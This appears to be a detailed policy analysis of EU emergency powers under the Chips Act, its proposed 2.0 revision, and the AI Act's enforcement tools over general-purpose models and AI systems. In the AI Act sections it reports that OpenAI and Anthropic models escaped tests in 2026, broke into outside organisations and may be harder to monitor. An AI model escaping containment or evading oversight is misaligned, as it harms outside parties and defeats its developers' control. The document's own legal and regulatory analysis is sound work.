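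The Commission can also bind other chip companies that accepted this possibility when they received public support. According to the preamble, this means support intended to increase production capacity. A government that left this condition out of a company's aid terms cannot add it once a shortage begins.

Finally, the Commission can give a priority order to a chip company in the EU that is already under one from a foreign government, if the foreign order significantly affects critical sectors. The company has to report the foreign order. Suppose a foreign government orders a factory in Austria to supply that government's army first, which causes European power companies to lose their deliveries. The Commission could then order the factory to put the power companies first. The factory's owner would face conflicting orders, and EU law cannot protect it from penalties in the other country.

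The crisis powers do not cover any other chip factory in the EU, however useful its products would be. They also do not cover factories abroad, except that any European owners have to answer questions about them.

### How the Commission makes an order

Priority-rated orders are a last resort. Only chip users in a critical sector and companies that supply such a sector can benefit. Their work must be disrupted or at risk, and they must have taken sensible precautions that proved insufficient. The Commission can ask them for evidence. The precautions requirement prevents companies from running down their stocks and relying on the Commission to rescue them, but it could also harm people who were not at fault, such as patients whose equipment supplier had been careless.

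Before issuing an order, the Commission must consult the Semiconductor Board and hear the chipmaker on whether the order is feasible. It may not issue the order if the factory lacks the technology or capacity to fill it, even with priority over other orders. It also may not issue the order if doing so would place an unreasonable economic burden on the company and cause it particular hardship. The Act sets no time limit for this hearing.

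The hearing is the company's main protection, because Article 26 has no procedure for asking the Commission to reconsider an order. The company could still challenge the order in the EU courts, as it could any Commission decision addressed to it. If the Commission imposes a penalty, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The price must be "fair and reasonable". The preamble suggests starting from average market prices over recent years and adding an amount for inflation or higher energy costs where justified. In a severe shortage, market prices can rise far above that average, so a chipmaker may have to give up a good deal of profit.

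If the company must break other contracts to fill the order, it is not liable to those customers, but only as far as the breach was necessary. Unlike IMERA, the Act does not limit this protection to contracts under the law of a member state, though a court outside the EU might not recognise it. The preamble advises chipmakers that might receive such orders to mention the possibility in their contracts.

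The penalty for refusing is much heavier than IMERA's maximum fine of €100,000. It can reach 1.5% of daily turnover for each working day of non-compliance, or 0.5% for small and medium-sized businesses. For a company with annual turnover of €10 billion, that is about €410,000 a day if daily turnover means annual turnover divided by 365. As with the fines for bad information, the Commission must show intent or gross negligence and give the company at least 14 days to respond.

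The Commission must also adopt an implementing act setting out the practical arrangements for these orders, including safeguards to keep their volume no higher than necessary. A committee of member states votes on it, and the urgent procedure is not available. The Chips Act sets no deadline for this step, so the tool will be ready on the first day of a crisis only if the Commission has adopted the implementing act beforehand.

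### An example: controller chips for a hospital supplier

Suppose a factory fire and an export ban have cut off much of Europe's supply of microcontrollers, the small chips that run everyday machines, and the Council has activated the crisis stage. A Danish company that makes infusion pumps for hospitals needs 200,000 of these chips. It has six weeks of stock left, and neither its usual supplier nor its backup can deliver.

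The pump maker qualifies for help because it supplies the health sector, its production is at risk, and it had taken precautions. The Commission now has to find a factory, and three in the EU look suitable. The first is an older plant with no special status and no conditions attached to its public support, so the Commission can only ask, not order. The second has the status but uses the wrong manufacturing process, which rules out an order on technical grounds. The third is an open EU foundry that already makes this controller.

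The Commission consults the Semiconductor Board and hears the foundry, which says it can deliver 120,000 chips in four months by delaying work for a carmaker, but that any more would endanger the business. The Commission orders 120,000, sets the deadline and fixes the price at €3 each, based on recent averages, although desperate buyers are paying €15. The order still leaves the pump maker 80,000 chips short.

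If the foundry could have sold those chips at €15, obeying the order would cost it €1.44 million. With annual sales of €2 billion, it would face a penalty of up to about €82,000 for each working day it refused, so after 18 working days refusing could cost more than obeying. The carmaker gets its chips late and cannot claim damages for the delay the order made necessary. The foundry is liable for any further delay it causes by fitting in another well-paying customer.

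### Common purchasing

Two or more member states can ask the Commission to buy crisis-relevant products on their behalf, and any other member state can join in. The Commission can decline if it gives reasons. Otherwise it draws up an agreement with the governments, runs the procurement and signs the contracts. It can also pay a company to produce or develop something in exchange for a priority right to the result, which makes joint purchasing the only one of the three crisis tools that might add to supply.

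Article 27 is weaker than IMERA's version in that participants can still buy the same chips separately, and so may bid against the Commission. It also suits governments poorly, because they seldom buy bare chips and the definition of crisis-relevant products does not cover finished equipment. In the hospital example, the Commission could buy controllers for the infusion pumps but not the pumps themselves, and the participating governments would then have to pass the controllers on to the pump maker.

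### The case against the duty, and the answer

Chipmakers have several reasons to object to priority-rated orders. The orders limit their freedom to run their business, choose their contracts and use their property, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. The orders also make a manufacturer look less reliable to its customers. And a company deciding where to build a factory may prefer a place where no government can rearrange its production.

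The legislators responded in the preamble that the limits on these rights are proportionate. The hearing, the fair price, the hardship exemption and the protection from lawsuits in Article 26 support that claim and deal well enough with the legal complaint. These safeguards do less about the commercial complaint, because a carmaker could still be left without chips and unable to sue.

The legislators also narrowed the power by changing the definition of crisis-relevant products. The Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)46*, included products of strategic importance for remedying a chip crisis "or economic effects thereof". The final definition requires a link to the crucial functions of a critical sector, so it is much harder to use an order just to limit economic damage.

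The main answer to the industry, however, is that the duty comes with public support. Companies apply voluntarily for the special status, and facilities that have it count as being in the public interest. Authorities must process their permits as quickly as the law allows, and the facilities get preferential access to the EU's pilot lines, where companies test new manufacturing methods. Member states may also subsidise them, within the EU's rules on state aid.

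Most of these benefits arrive while the factory is being built, so a company could take them and then drop the status. To prevent this, the Act keeps a facility subject to priority-rated orders after it loses its status, for as long as the status would have lasted. The corresponding article in the 2022 text, as EU Monitor reproduces it, took away the facility's rights without mentioning any continuing duty.

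This is a fair bargain for a company that has received a large subsidy, but the status does not guarantee any money, because member states "may" provide support and do not have to. Companies under a foreign priority order may never have made such a bargain. The justification for binding them has to be that they are already rearranging production for another government and European hospitals should not lose out as a result. Tying the duty to public support also limits its reach, since the Commission has the least power over factories that never needed help.

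### What the Chips Act 2.0 would change

The European Commission's proposal of 3 June 2026 would keep the crisis stage almost as it is, with the same 12-month limit, maximum penalties and two conditions. The explanatory memorandum names the Council in one place and the Commission in another as the body that activates the crisis stage, but Article 39 of the proposal leaves the decision with the Council. The memorandum mentions a right to ask for a review of a priority-rated order, but the articles provide only for a hearing beforehand, as now.

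#### Questions before a crisis

The biggest change would be that the Commission could require companies to answer questions after an alert and a meeting of the Semiconductor Board, without waiting for the Council to activate the crisis stage. A late or false answer could bring a fine of up to €300,000.

These early requests would also reach more companies than crisis-stage requests. They would cover the whole supply chain up to the finished product, so the Commission could ask the pump maker as well as the chip factory. They would apply to any company in that chain that sells products or services in the EU, including foreign ones, though collecting a fine from a company with no European assets could be difficult.

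This addresses a weakness in the current law, under which the Commission needs solid evidence of a crisis before it can use the power that would best help it gather that evidence. The memorandum is also confusing here, because it states that any information request requires an active crisis stage, which contradicts Article 38 of the proposal.

#### The data platform

Companies could avoid individual questions before a crisis by joining a new supply-chain platform. Industry would run it with start-up money from the EU. The Commission estimates that supporting its launch and operation would cost about €70 million. Members would supply data for a digital model of the chip supply chain. In return they would get early warnings, stress-test results and anonymised reports on shared risks. The platform's representative would have to tell the Commission about current or expected disruptions.

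Membership would be open to European companies and to those from certain partner countries, such as those with an EU free-trade agreement. Production facilities with the proposal's new special status would have to join. Membership would be voluntary for everyone else, so the model's quality would depend on the data that companies chose to share.

Confidentiality is a further problem. The platform could warn the Commission that microcontrollers are running short across Europe, but to write a priority-rated order, the Commission needs to know which factory can make which controller. It might not be able to require the platform's members to disclose this until the crisis stage.

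#### More companies under the duty, and compulsory stocks

The proposal would merge the two special statuses into one, the *European semiconductor technology initiative*, and open it to more of the industry, including makers of materials, circuit boards and advanced packaging, and some chip designers. All of these, along with certain "strategic projects", could receive priority-rated orders. Factories that already have a status would stay under the 2023 rules until that status expires. The articles do not specify whether a single Council vote would activate the duty under both laws.

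A less prominent power might help hospitals more. The Commission could designate a sector as "risk-prone" and recommend precautions to its companies. If they did too little, it could require them to arrange a second supplier or stockpile specified chips. The Commission would have to consult the Semiconductor Board, but it could use the power without a crisis or a Council vote. Stockpiles would also help with shortages that no European factory can relieve.

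#### The blueprint and the timetable

The Commission plans to publish a crisis blueprint by the second quarter of 2027, setting out who does what before and during a chip crisis. It could finish the blueprint while Parliament and the Council are still negotiating the proposed law, because the blueprint is not part of that law. The blueprint would draw on a rehearsal the Commission held with member states in 2025, the same year a dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia disrupted supplies.

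The Council received the proposal on 3 June 2026, at the start of the ordinary legislative procedure. The proposal does not cover Parliament and the Council's progress since then. If they took 590 days, as they did for the first Chips Act, the new one would enter into force in mid-January 2028.

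## The AI Act's powers over general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose AI model, test the model, ask the provider to fix it or take it off the EU market, and fine a provider that refuses. None of this needs a Council vote. At some stages the AI Office must consult or inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, but the Board cannot veto any of these actions.

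It is less clear how far these powers reach, because the AI Act is a product-safety law and the OpenAI and Anthropic models that alarmed European officials in summer 2026 broke into outside organisations during testing.

### Which models and which duties

Under Article 53, every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must document how it built and tested the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

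Article 55 adds heavier duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. These providers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models and their hardware against attack, and report serious incidents.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* puts the cost of such training in early 2025 at tens of millions of euros. The Commission can add other models to this group on grounds such as their capabilities or number of users. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The AI Office should therefore know about most new frontier models before their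 release.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", without giving a number of days. The numbers come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. The July 2025 text of its safety and security chapter sets these deadlines for a first report:

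| What the model was involved in | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

(The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run a copy.)

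The time limit for reporting starts when the provider learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident. If criminals use a model to shut down a water company, the provider may find out only when investigators contact it. The provider must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

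Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. X has signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these deadlines, and Meta has signed none of it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta would still have to report without undue delay, but it has not agreed to a specific number of days.

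At least one provider has already failed to meet this duty. In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report the Act required. The duty already applied at the time, but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

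The AI Office has a secure tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It therefore does not depend entirely on providers' honesty.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

Under Article 90, the Act's independent scientific panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk group. The panel has 60 members, most of them academics, whose expertise includes cyberattacks and ways of measuring what models can do.

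A simple majority of the panel's members must support an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, which reproduces the panel's rules. That is 31 people when all 60 seats are filled. They must also give reasons for the alert, which could be difficult if the provider holds most of the evidence. The panel can ask the Commission to request information on its behalf.

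After an alert, the Commission may, but does not have to, use its powers once it has informed the AI Board. It can also act without an alert. An alert probably matters mainly because it would be awkward to ignore. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping their developers' control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

### Demanding information and testing the model

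Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission sets the deadline in each request. Before the Commission sends a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board. It can do this when documents are not enough to show whether the provider complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. The Commission can request access to the model and its source code, and the request must state a deadline and the possible fines.

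The European Commission adopted the procedural rules for these powers, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July. They entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves. Under these rules, the Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, the computers that host it and everything the provider's own employees can see. It can also ask for the ability to change the system while it runs, and it can require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch how the evaluators test its model.

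The Commission can bring in outside experts, either by appointing members of the scientific panel directly, which should save time, or by choosing from a standing list if it has set one up. It must check each expert's ties to AI companies, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months. This rule makes sense, but it may exclude some of the people who know the models best, because many independent evaluators work under contract for these companies.

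Neither Article 92 nor the procedural rules set a deadline for finishing an evaluation, although one of the Commission's strongest measures depends on the result.

### What the Commission can ask a provider to do

Article 93 is short. The European Commission's *Article 93*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, lets the Commission "request" a provider, where necessary and appropriate, to:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
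- implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Mitigation measures make a model less dangerous, for example through stronger safeguards against misuse. Restriction could mean offering the model only to vetted customers. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall takes back or disables what users already have. When a model runs on the provider's own servers, the provider can both withdraw and recall it by cutting off customers in the EU.

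The first item lets the Commission ask a provider without a copyright policy to comply, but it does not mention Article 55. If a provider neglects its security or fails to report an incident, the Commission can fine it but must base any request for measures on one of the other two items.

Structured dialogue is optional here too. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers a commitment to reduce the risk during the dialogue, the Commission can make it binding and close the matter. This would often be quicker than a dispute. A provider could use the talks to gain time, but the Commission is not obliged to continue them. If the provider later breaks its commitment, the Commission can reopen proceedings for a fine.

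#### What makes a request binding

Under Article 101, a provider can be fined if it intentionally or negligently ignores a request under Article 93, withholds information, gives false or incomplete answers, refuses access for an evaluation or breaches its other duties. Unlike a priority-rated request under IMERA, which a company can decline, refusing an Article 93 request can therefore lead to a fine.

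The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The 3% figure applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) gives a maximum of 1% for withholding information or refusing access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for these failures as for the others.

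These fines are far larger than IMERA's, but Article 93 gives the Commission no technical means of switching off a model. If a provider refused to comply, the model would keep running while officials prepared the fine. A large company with a European business to protect would probably comply, but a small laboratory with no assets in the EU might not.

#### Does a withdrawal need an evaluation first?

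Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission asks for mitigation measures, but does not require one for restriction, withdrawal or recall, although these are harsher. In an emergency, the Commission might therefore be able to use the harsher measures within days, without testing the model first.

On a literal reading, the Commission can ask a provider to withdraw a model without first evaluating it. The legislators included the evaluation condition in one item and left it out of the next, and courts usually assume that such differences are deliberate. The difference also makes practical sense, because officials need to understand what is wrong with a model to specify how a provider should repair it, but need to know much less to decide that it should be offline.

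The opposing view is that the three items are steps of increasing severity. It would be strange if the Commission had to test a model before asking for a better filter but could remove it from 27 countries without testing anything. EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, so the Commission should try milder steps first or show that they would fail. Christoph describes the powers as designed to escalate, with market restrictions for "the most extreme case". Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier similarly said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary", as quoted in KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

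An intermediate position is also possible, under which the Commission needs evidence of a breach or a serious risk but not a formal evaluation. The preamble gives this some support because it presents withdrawal as a way to make providers meet their obligations.

The literal reading, that the Commission can seek a withdrawal without first carrying out an evaluation, looks stronger. If every withdrawal required proof of systemic risk from an evaluation, the Commission could never remove an ordinary general-purpose model whose provider persistently ignored Article 53. It also couldn't make any request quickly when the provider of a dangerous model breached Article 55. Proportionality still governs how much evidence the Commission needs and whether a milder measure would do, but it doesn't require any particular way of collecting that evidence. Until a court rules, a cautious Commission lawyer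 might recommend at least a brief evaluation, which would take time.

### The right to be heard, and the urgent route

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and give the provider at least 10 working days to comment before adopting it.

Article 18 lets the authority act immediately, without first hearing the company, when the urgent need to protect health, safety or another public interest covered by the law leaves no time for a hearing. It must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. This exception should be easy to justify if attackers were using a model to shut down hospitals, but it would be harder to use if the danger were a forecast based on test results.

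Fines follow a slower procedure, with no equivalent exception. The Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings and must allow at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages, plus evidence. The provider can also ask to see the file. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

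#### An order before any proceedings

The fastest power may be Article 5(3) of the procedural rules of July 2026, which lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act. The Commission also needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that on a first look the provider seems to have broken the Act.

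This is an order, whereas Article 93 provides only for requests. It could also prevent a launch. Article 5(3) sets no hearing period and no limit on how long the order lasts.

But a provider could challenge the legal basis for interim orders. The Commission adopted the procedural rules as an implementing act, based on two articles of the AI Act that let it set out the details of evaluations and fine proceedings. Such an act can specify how to use an existing power but cannot create a new one. Article 93 does not mention interim orders, and the preamble to the procedural rules does not explain the source of this power. By contrast, the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, itself includes the power to order interim measures.

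The Commission can reasonably argue that the interim order only combines its existing powers to ask for a withdrawal under the AI Act and to skip the hearing in urgent cases under Article 18. The committee of member states also backed the rules. But it is unclear whether a provider could be fined solely for defying the order, because Article 101 refers to measures requested under Article 93.

Requiring an apparent infringement creates another gap, because a provider may follow every rule and still discover that its model has an unexpected, dangerous ability. The Commission would then have to use Article 93, which does not explicitly require a breach.

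A provider can challenge binding measures in the EU courts, but a challenge does not automatically suspend them. A model ordered off the market would therefore have to stay off it unless a judge decided otherwise.

### Models the powers may not reach

#### Models not on the EU market

The rules for general-purpose models apply to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges customers. A company that builds its model into its own product and sells that product in the EU has also placed the model on the market.

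If a provider has never offered its model in the EU, the Commission cannot withdraw it from the EU market, but someone elsewhere could still use it to attack a European power grid. The same problem arises after a successful withdrawal, because the model may keep running in other countries and could be used against Europe over the internet.

#### Models inside a laboratory

Companies often use their newest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Under the Act's preamble, certain purely internal uses do not count as placing a model on the market, but this exemption excludes models that pose systemic risk, which include the most capable ones.

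That does not automatically bring them under the Act. The passage concerns models that a provider has built into a system that it has put on the market or into service, and the Act defines both steps in relation to the EU. A laboratory that runs a model only on its own computers in California could argue that it has done neither.

Article 2(8) goes further by excluding research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market or enters service. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that several lawyers think this exclusion puts the incidents of summer 2026 outside the Act.

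The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers a model's whole life, starting with its large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training. The Commission has some good arguments based on the Act's text. Article 55 expressly includes risks that may stem from the development of a model, and the duty to notify the Commission about a large model can begin before training ends. These provisions would have little effect if the Act applied only from release.

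This argument is strongest for a model that the company intends to sell in Europe, and the Commission's questions and answers describe the early duties as applying to such models. It is much weaker for a model the company plans to keep for itself. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing.

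The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* describes this as planned testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval. If an AI agent escapes from a closed test and attacks a real company, nobody planned or approved that, so this exception probably adds little to the argument that the exemption does not apply.

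Even if the Commission is right about the duties, its strongest measures fit these cases poorly, because taking a model off the market achieves nothing if the model was never on it. The Commission would need to require mitigation measures, which it can do only after completing an evaluation. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that these could include cutting a model's internet access until its provider fixes the safety problems. That would be useful, but a provider could contest whether the Commission may dictate how a laboratory outside the EU runs its tests.

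#### Open weights that people have already downloaded

Some companies publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run the models. The Act exempts many of these open models from some of the documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk. Providers of open models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, as providers of closed models with systemic risk must.

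A model is much harder to recall once its files have been published. The Commission can ask the provider to remove them from its website, but the provider cannot disable copies on thousands of other computers, and users can strip out the safeguards. A recall would therefore not take the model out of use. The preamble acknowledges that compliance measures may be harder to implement after an open release, and the Commission concludes that providers may need to deal with systemic risks before release.

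In practice, the Commission's best chance to intervene is between the notification of a large model and its release. It could demand the safety tests, evaluate the model and, if the provider seems to have broken the rules, try to stop publication with an interim order. Once the weights are published, authorities can still act against products built on the model, but they cannot recall the weights.

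### The AI Office's staff and technical skills

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, but most of them did not supervise general-purpose models. Its regulation and compliance team had 34 people and its AI safety team had 38, a Commission official told Soares. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all the new posts went to these two teams, they would have 110 people to supervise every general-purpose model in the EU.

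It is hard to say how many people the job needs. Pour Demain, a think tank that favours strong AI rules, recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which also wants active enforcement, said only about 35 people were working on it and concluded that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This seems sensible, since even a much larger office could not examine every model closely.

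Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in a parliamentary answer that most of the AI Office's safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The EU's cybersecurity agency also helps, and the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing models. But Christoph warns that few independent evaluators have the skills to assess frontier models. The Office would have to compete for them with the laboratories it supervises, which can pay more.

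Without its own testing, the Office depends on what companies tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain noted that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, including claims about computing power and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

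### What the Commission had done by early December 2026

The European Commission calls technical dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

It used those powers for the first time on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information to model providers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The safety questions covered how providers protect their models against security threats, whether they allow outside testing and how they monitor models after release. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

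OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile voluntarily handed over documents about their summer incidents. Constantin reported in October, citing Euronews, that the AI Office had found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. According to a report that Uuk summarised in November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected anyone in the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about evidence that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

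*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a model evaluation, a market restriction or a fine under the AI Act.

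This record shows that the Office can send questions quickly and follow up when the answers are poor. It is a weak test of the emergency powers, because the incidents were over before the Commission could use these powers.

### Can the Commission use these powers in practice?

Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient but that the AI Office lacks the political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them immediately. Benifei helped write the law and has a reason to defend it, but the staff numbers support the claim about the Office's shortcomings.

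Pandit regards market restrictions as one of the Act's strongest tools but thinks providers can easily avoid them. A provider can say it has fixed the problem, or shut down the model and switch to another. New models now appear every few months, so the Commission could spend weeks building a case against one that its provider was about to replace. A binding commitment on how the provider tests all its models would be harder to evade, if the Commission could obtain one.

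The Digital Services Act gives some idea of the pace of enforcement to expect. Its main duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, followed by TikTok, Meta and others. According to Christoph, none of those early cases led to a fine in the first year, even though the team had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience from competition cases. But Christoph thinks the early proceedings made platforms take the law more seriously.

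Politics may also slow the Commission down. When it announced a fine of €890 million for Google under another digital law in 2026, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. Most of the leading models come from American companies, so ordering one off the EU market could provoke a similar reaction. It would also cut off European businesses and public services that use the model. The Commission would accept these consequences more readily during a visible attack than after a worrying test result, even though acting on the test result might prevent the attack.

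## The AI Act's powers over AI systems on the market

The AI Act also lets authorities act against a single AI system. An AI system is a finished application that runs on one or more models, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. If one company's chatbot is harming its users, an authority can remove that chatbot without restricting the model or anyone else's products.

National market surveillance authorities hold most of these powers, but the AI Office is now the only authority for many of the best-known systems, including ChatGPT. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus also postponed most of the duties that authorities could enforce against providers, so for now the powers cover much less than legislators originally planned.

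### From a suspicion to a national ban

Under the main procedure, set out in the European Commission's *Article 79*, a national authority must evaluate whether an AI system complies with the AI Act if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority can demand the provider's documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The Act sets no deadline for the evaluation.

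If the system breaks the rules, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if another EU law on that type of product sets a shorter limit. The company has the same right to be heard as a model provider, with the same exception for urgent cases.

The company must make the correction everywhere in the EU where it has supplied the system. A cooperative company can therefore solve the problem in all 27 countries within three weeks of one country's order, without any further procedure.

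If the company does not do enough in time, the authority must ban or restrict the system, withdraw it or recall it. These measures are provisional and apply only in the authority's own country. The authority must notify the Commission and the other member states "without undue delay", describing the risk, its measures and the company's arguments. It must also state whether the cause is a prohibited practice, a high-risk system that does not meet the requirements, a flawed technical standard or a breach of the transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine.

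### From one country to the whole EU

Other national authorities and the Commission have three months from the notification to object, or 30 days for prohibited practices. If none of them objects, the ban counts as justified, and authorities in the other countries must restrict the system too.

If an authority objects, or the Commission thinks the ban violates EU law, the Commission consults the country and the company and decides whether the ban is justified. *Article 81*, in the online edition of the Act by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gives the Commission six months to decide, or 60 days for prohibited practices. This period also runs from the notification, so an objection on the last possible day leaves the Commission only half of it. Neither article suspends the ban in the meantime. If the Commission upholds the ban, all member states must take appropriate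 restrictive measures. If it rejects the ban, the country must lift it.

| Step | Normal limit | Limit for prohibited practices |
|---|---|---|
| Authority evaluates the system | None | None |
| Company corrects, withdraws or recalls it | 15 working days, or less under another product law | The same |
| Other countries or the Commission object | 3 months from notification | 30 days from notification |
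| Commission decides on a disputed ban | 6 months from notification | 60 days from notification |

The Digital Omnibus left all of these deadlines unchanged.

### An example: a chatbot that undresses people

Suppose a small Portuguese company sells a chatbot that runs on another company's model. A woman in Lithuania complains to the country's Communications Regulatory Authority that a colleague used the chatbot to turn a holiday photo of her into a realistic nude image.

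Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited companies from selling systems that make such images without the person's consent. The ban applies if this is what the system is for. It also applies if the images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The Lithuanian case could then go as follows:

- **Day 0:** The authority receives the complaint.
- **Day 28:** It finishes its evaluation and finds the safeguards inadequate. (Four weeks is a guess, because the law sets no limit.)
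- **Day 42:** The company's 10 working days to comment end.
- **Day 43:** The authority orders the company to fix the chatbot or withdraw it within 15 working days.
- **Day 64:** The time runs out. The company has added a filter, but users can easily get around it.
- **Day 65:** The authority bans the chatbot in Lithuania and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
- **Day 95:** If nobody has objected, the ban counts as justified and the other 26 countries must act.
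- **Day 125:** If someone has objected, this is the Commission's last day to decide.

If the chatbot had only broken the transparency rules, the last two steps would come around day 157 and day 249.

In an emergency, the authority could evaluate the chatbot in two or three days, postpone the hearing and give the company 24 hours to comply, so Lithuania might have its ban within a week. Other countries could take their own measures at once, but would not have to until the 30 days had passed or the Commission had decided. An early objection would let the Commission rule before the 30 days were over, which could speed up the process.

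### Which duties apply now

Authorities can issue an order under Article 79 only if an AI system breaches the AI Act, and the Act's most detailed safety duties do not apply yet. These duties cover high-risk systems, a legal category for AI in sensitive uses, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the duties for sensitive uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For regulated products, they now start on 2 August 2028. The legislators explained that technical standards were late and that many countries had been slow to set up their authorities.

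The delay could last much longer for systems already in use. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules cover it only if its design later changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same type. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery almost entirely out of the AI Act and into the EU's machinery law.

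For now, authorities can therefore use Article 79 mainly against prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency rules. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by Springlex, also describes the procedure as covering these two groups, along with high-risk systems. If a general chatbot gives users workable instructions for attacking a water company, but has no prohibited purpose and clearly tells users that it is a machine, it is hard to say which of these rules it breaks. An authority might try Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products, which has its own provisions on products that pose a serious risk, but the chatbot's provider would probably dispute whether that law covers this kind of danger.

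### Systems that comply and are still dangerous

Article 82 of the AI Act covers systems that meet every requirement but still pose a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. If an authority finds such a risk after an evaluation, it must require the company to remove it. The authority can set a time limit, and the company must fix the system throughout the EU.

The country must immediately inform the Commission and the other member states. The Commission then consults those involved, decides whether the measure is justified and, where necessary, proposes other measures. Unlike Article 81, Article 82 sets no deadline for this decision and does not specify what other member states must do afterwards.

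The larger limitation is that Article 82 covers only high-risk systems. Most general chatbots are not in that category, and the rules that define it do not start to apply until December 2027. Until then the article will probably have little or no practical use.

### Incident reports

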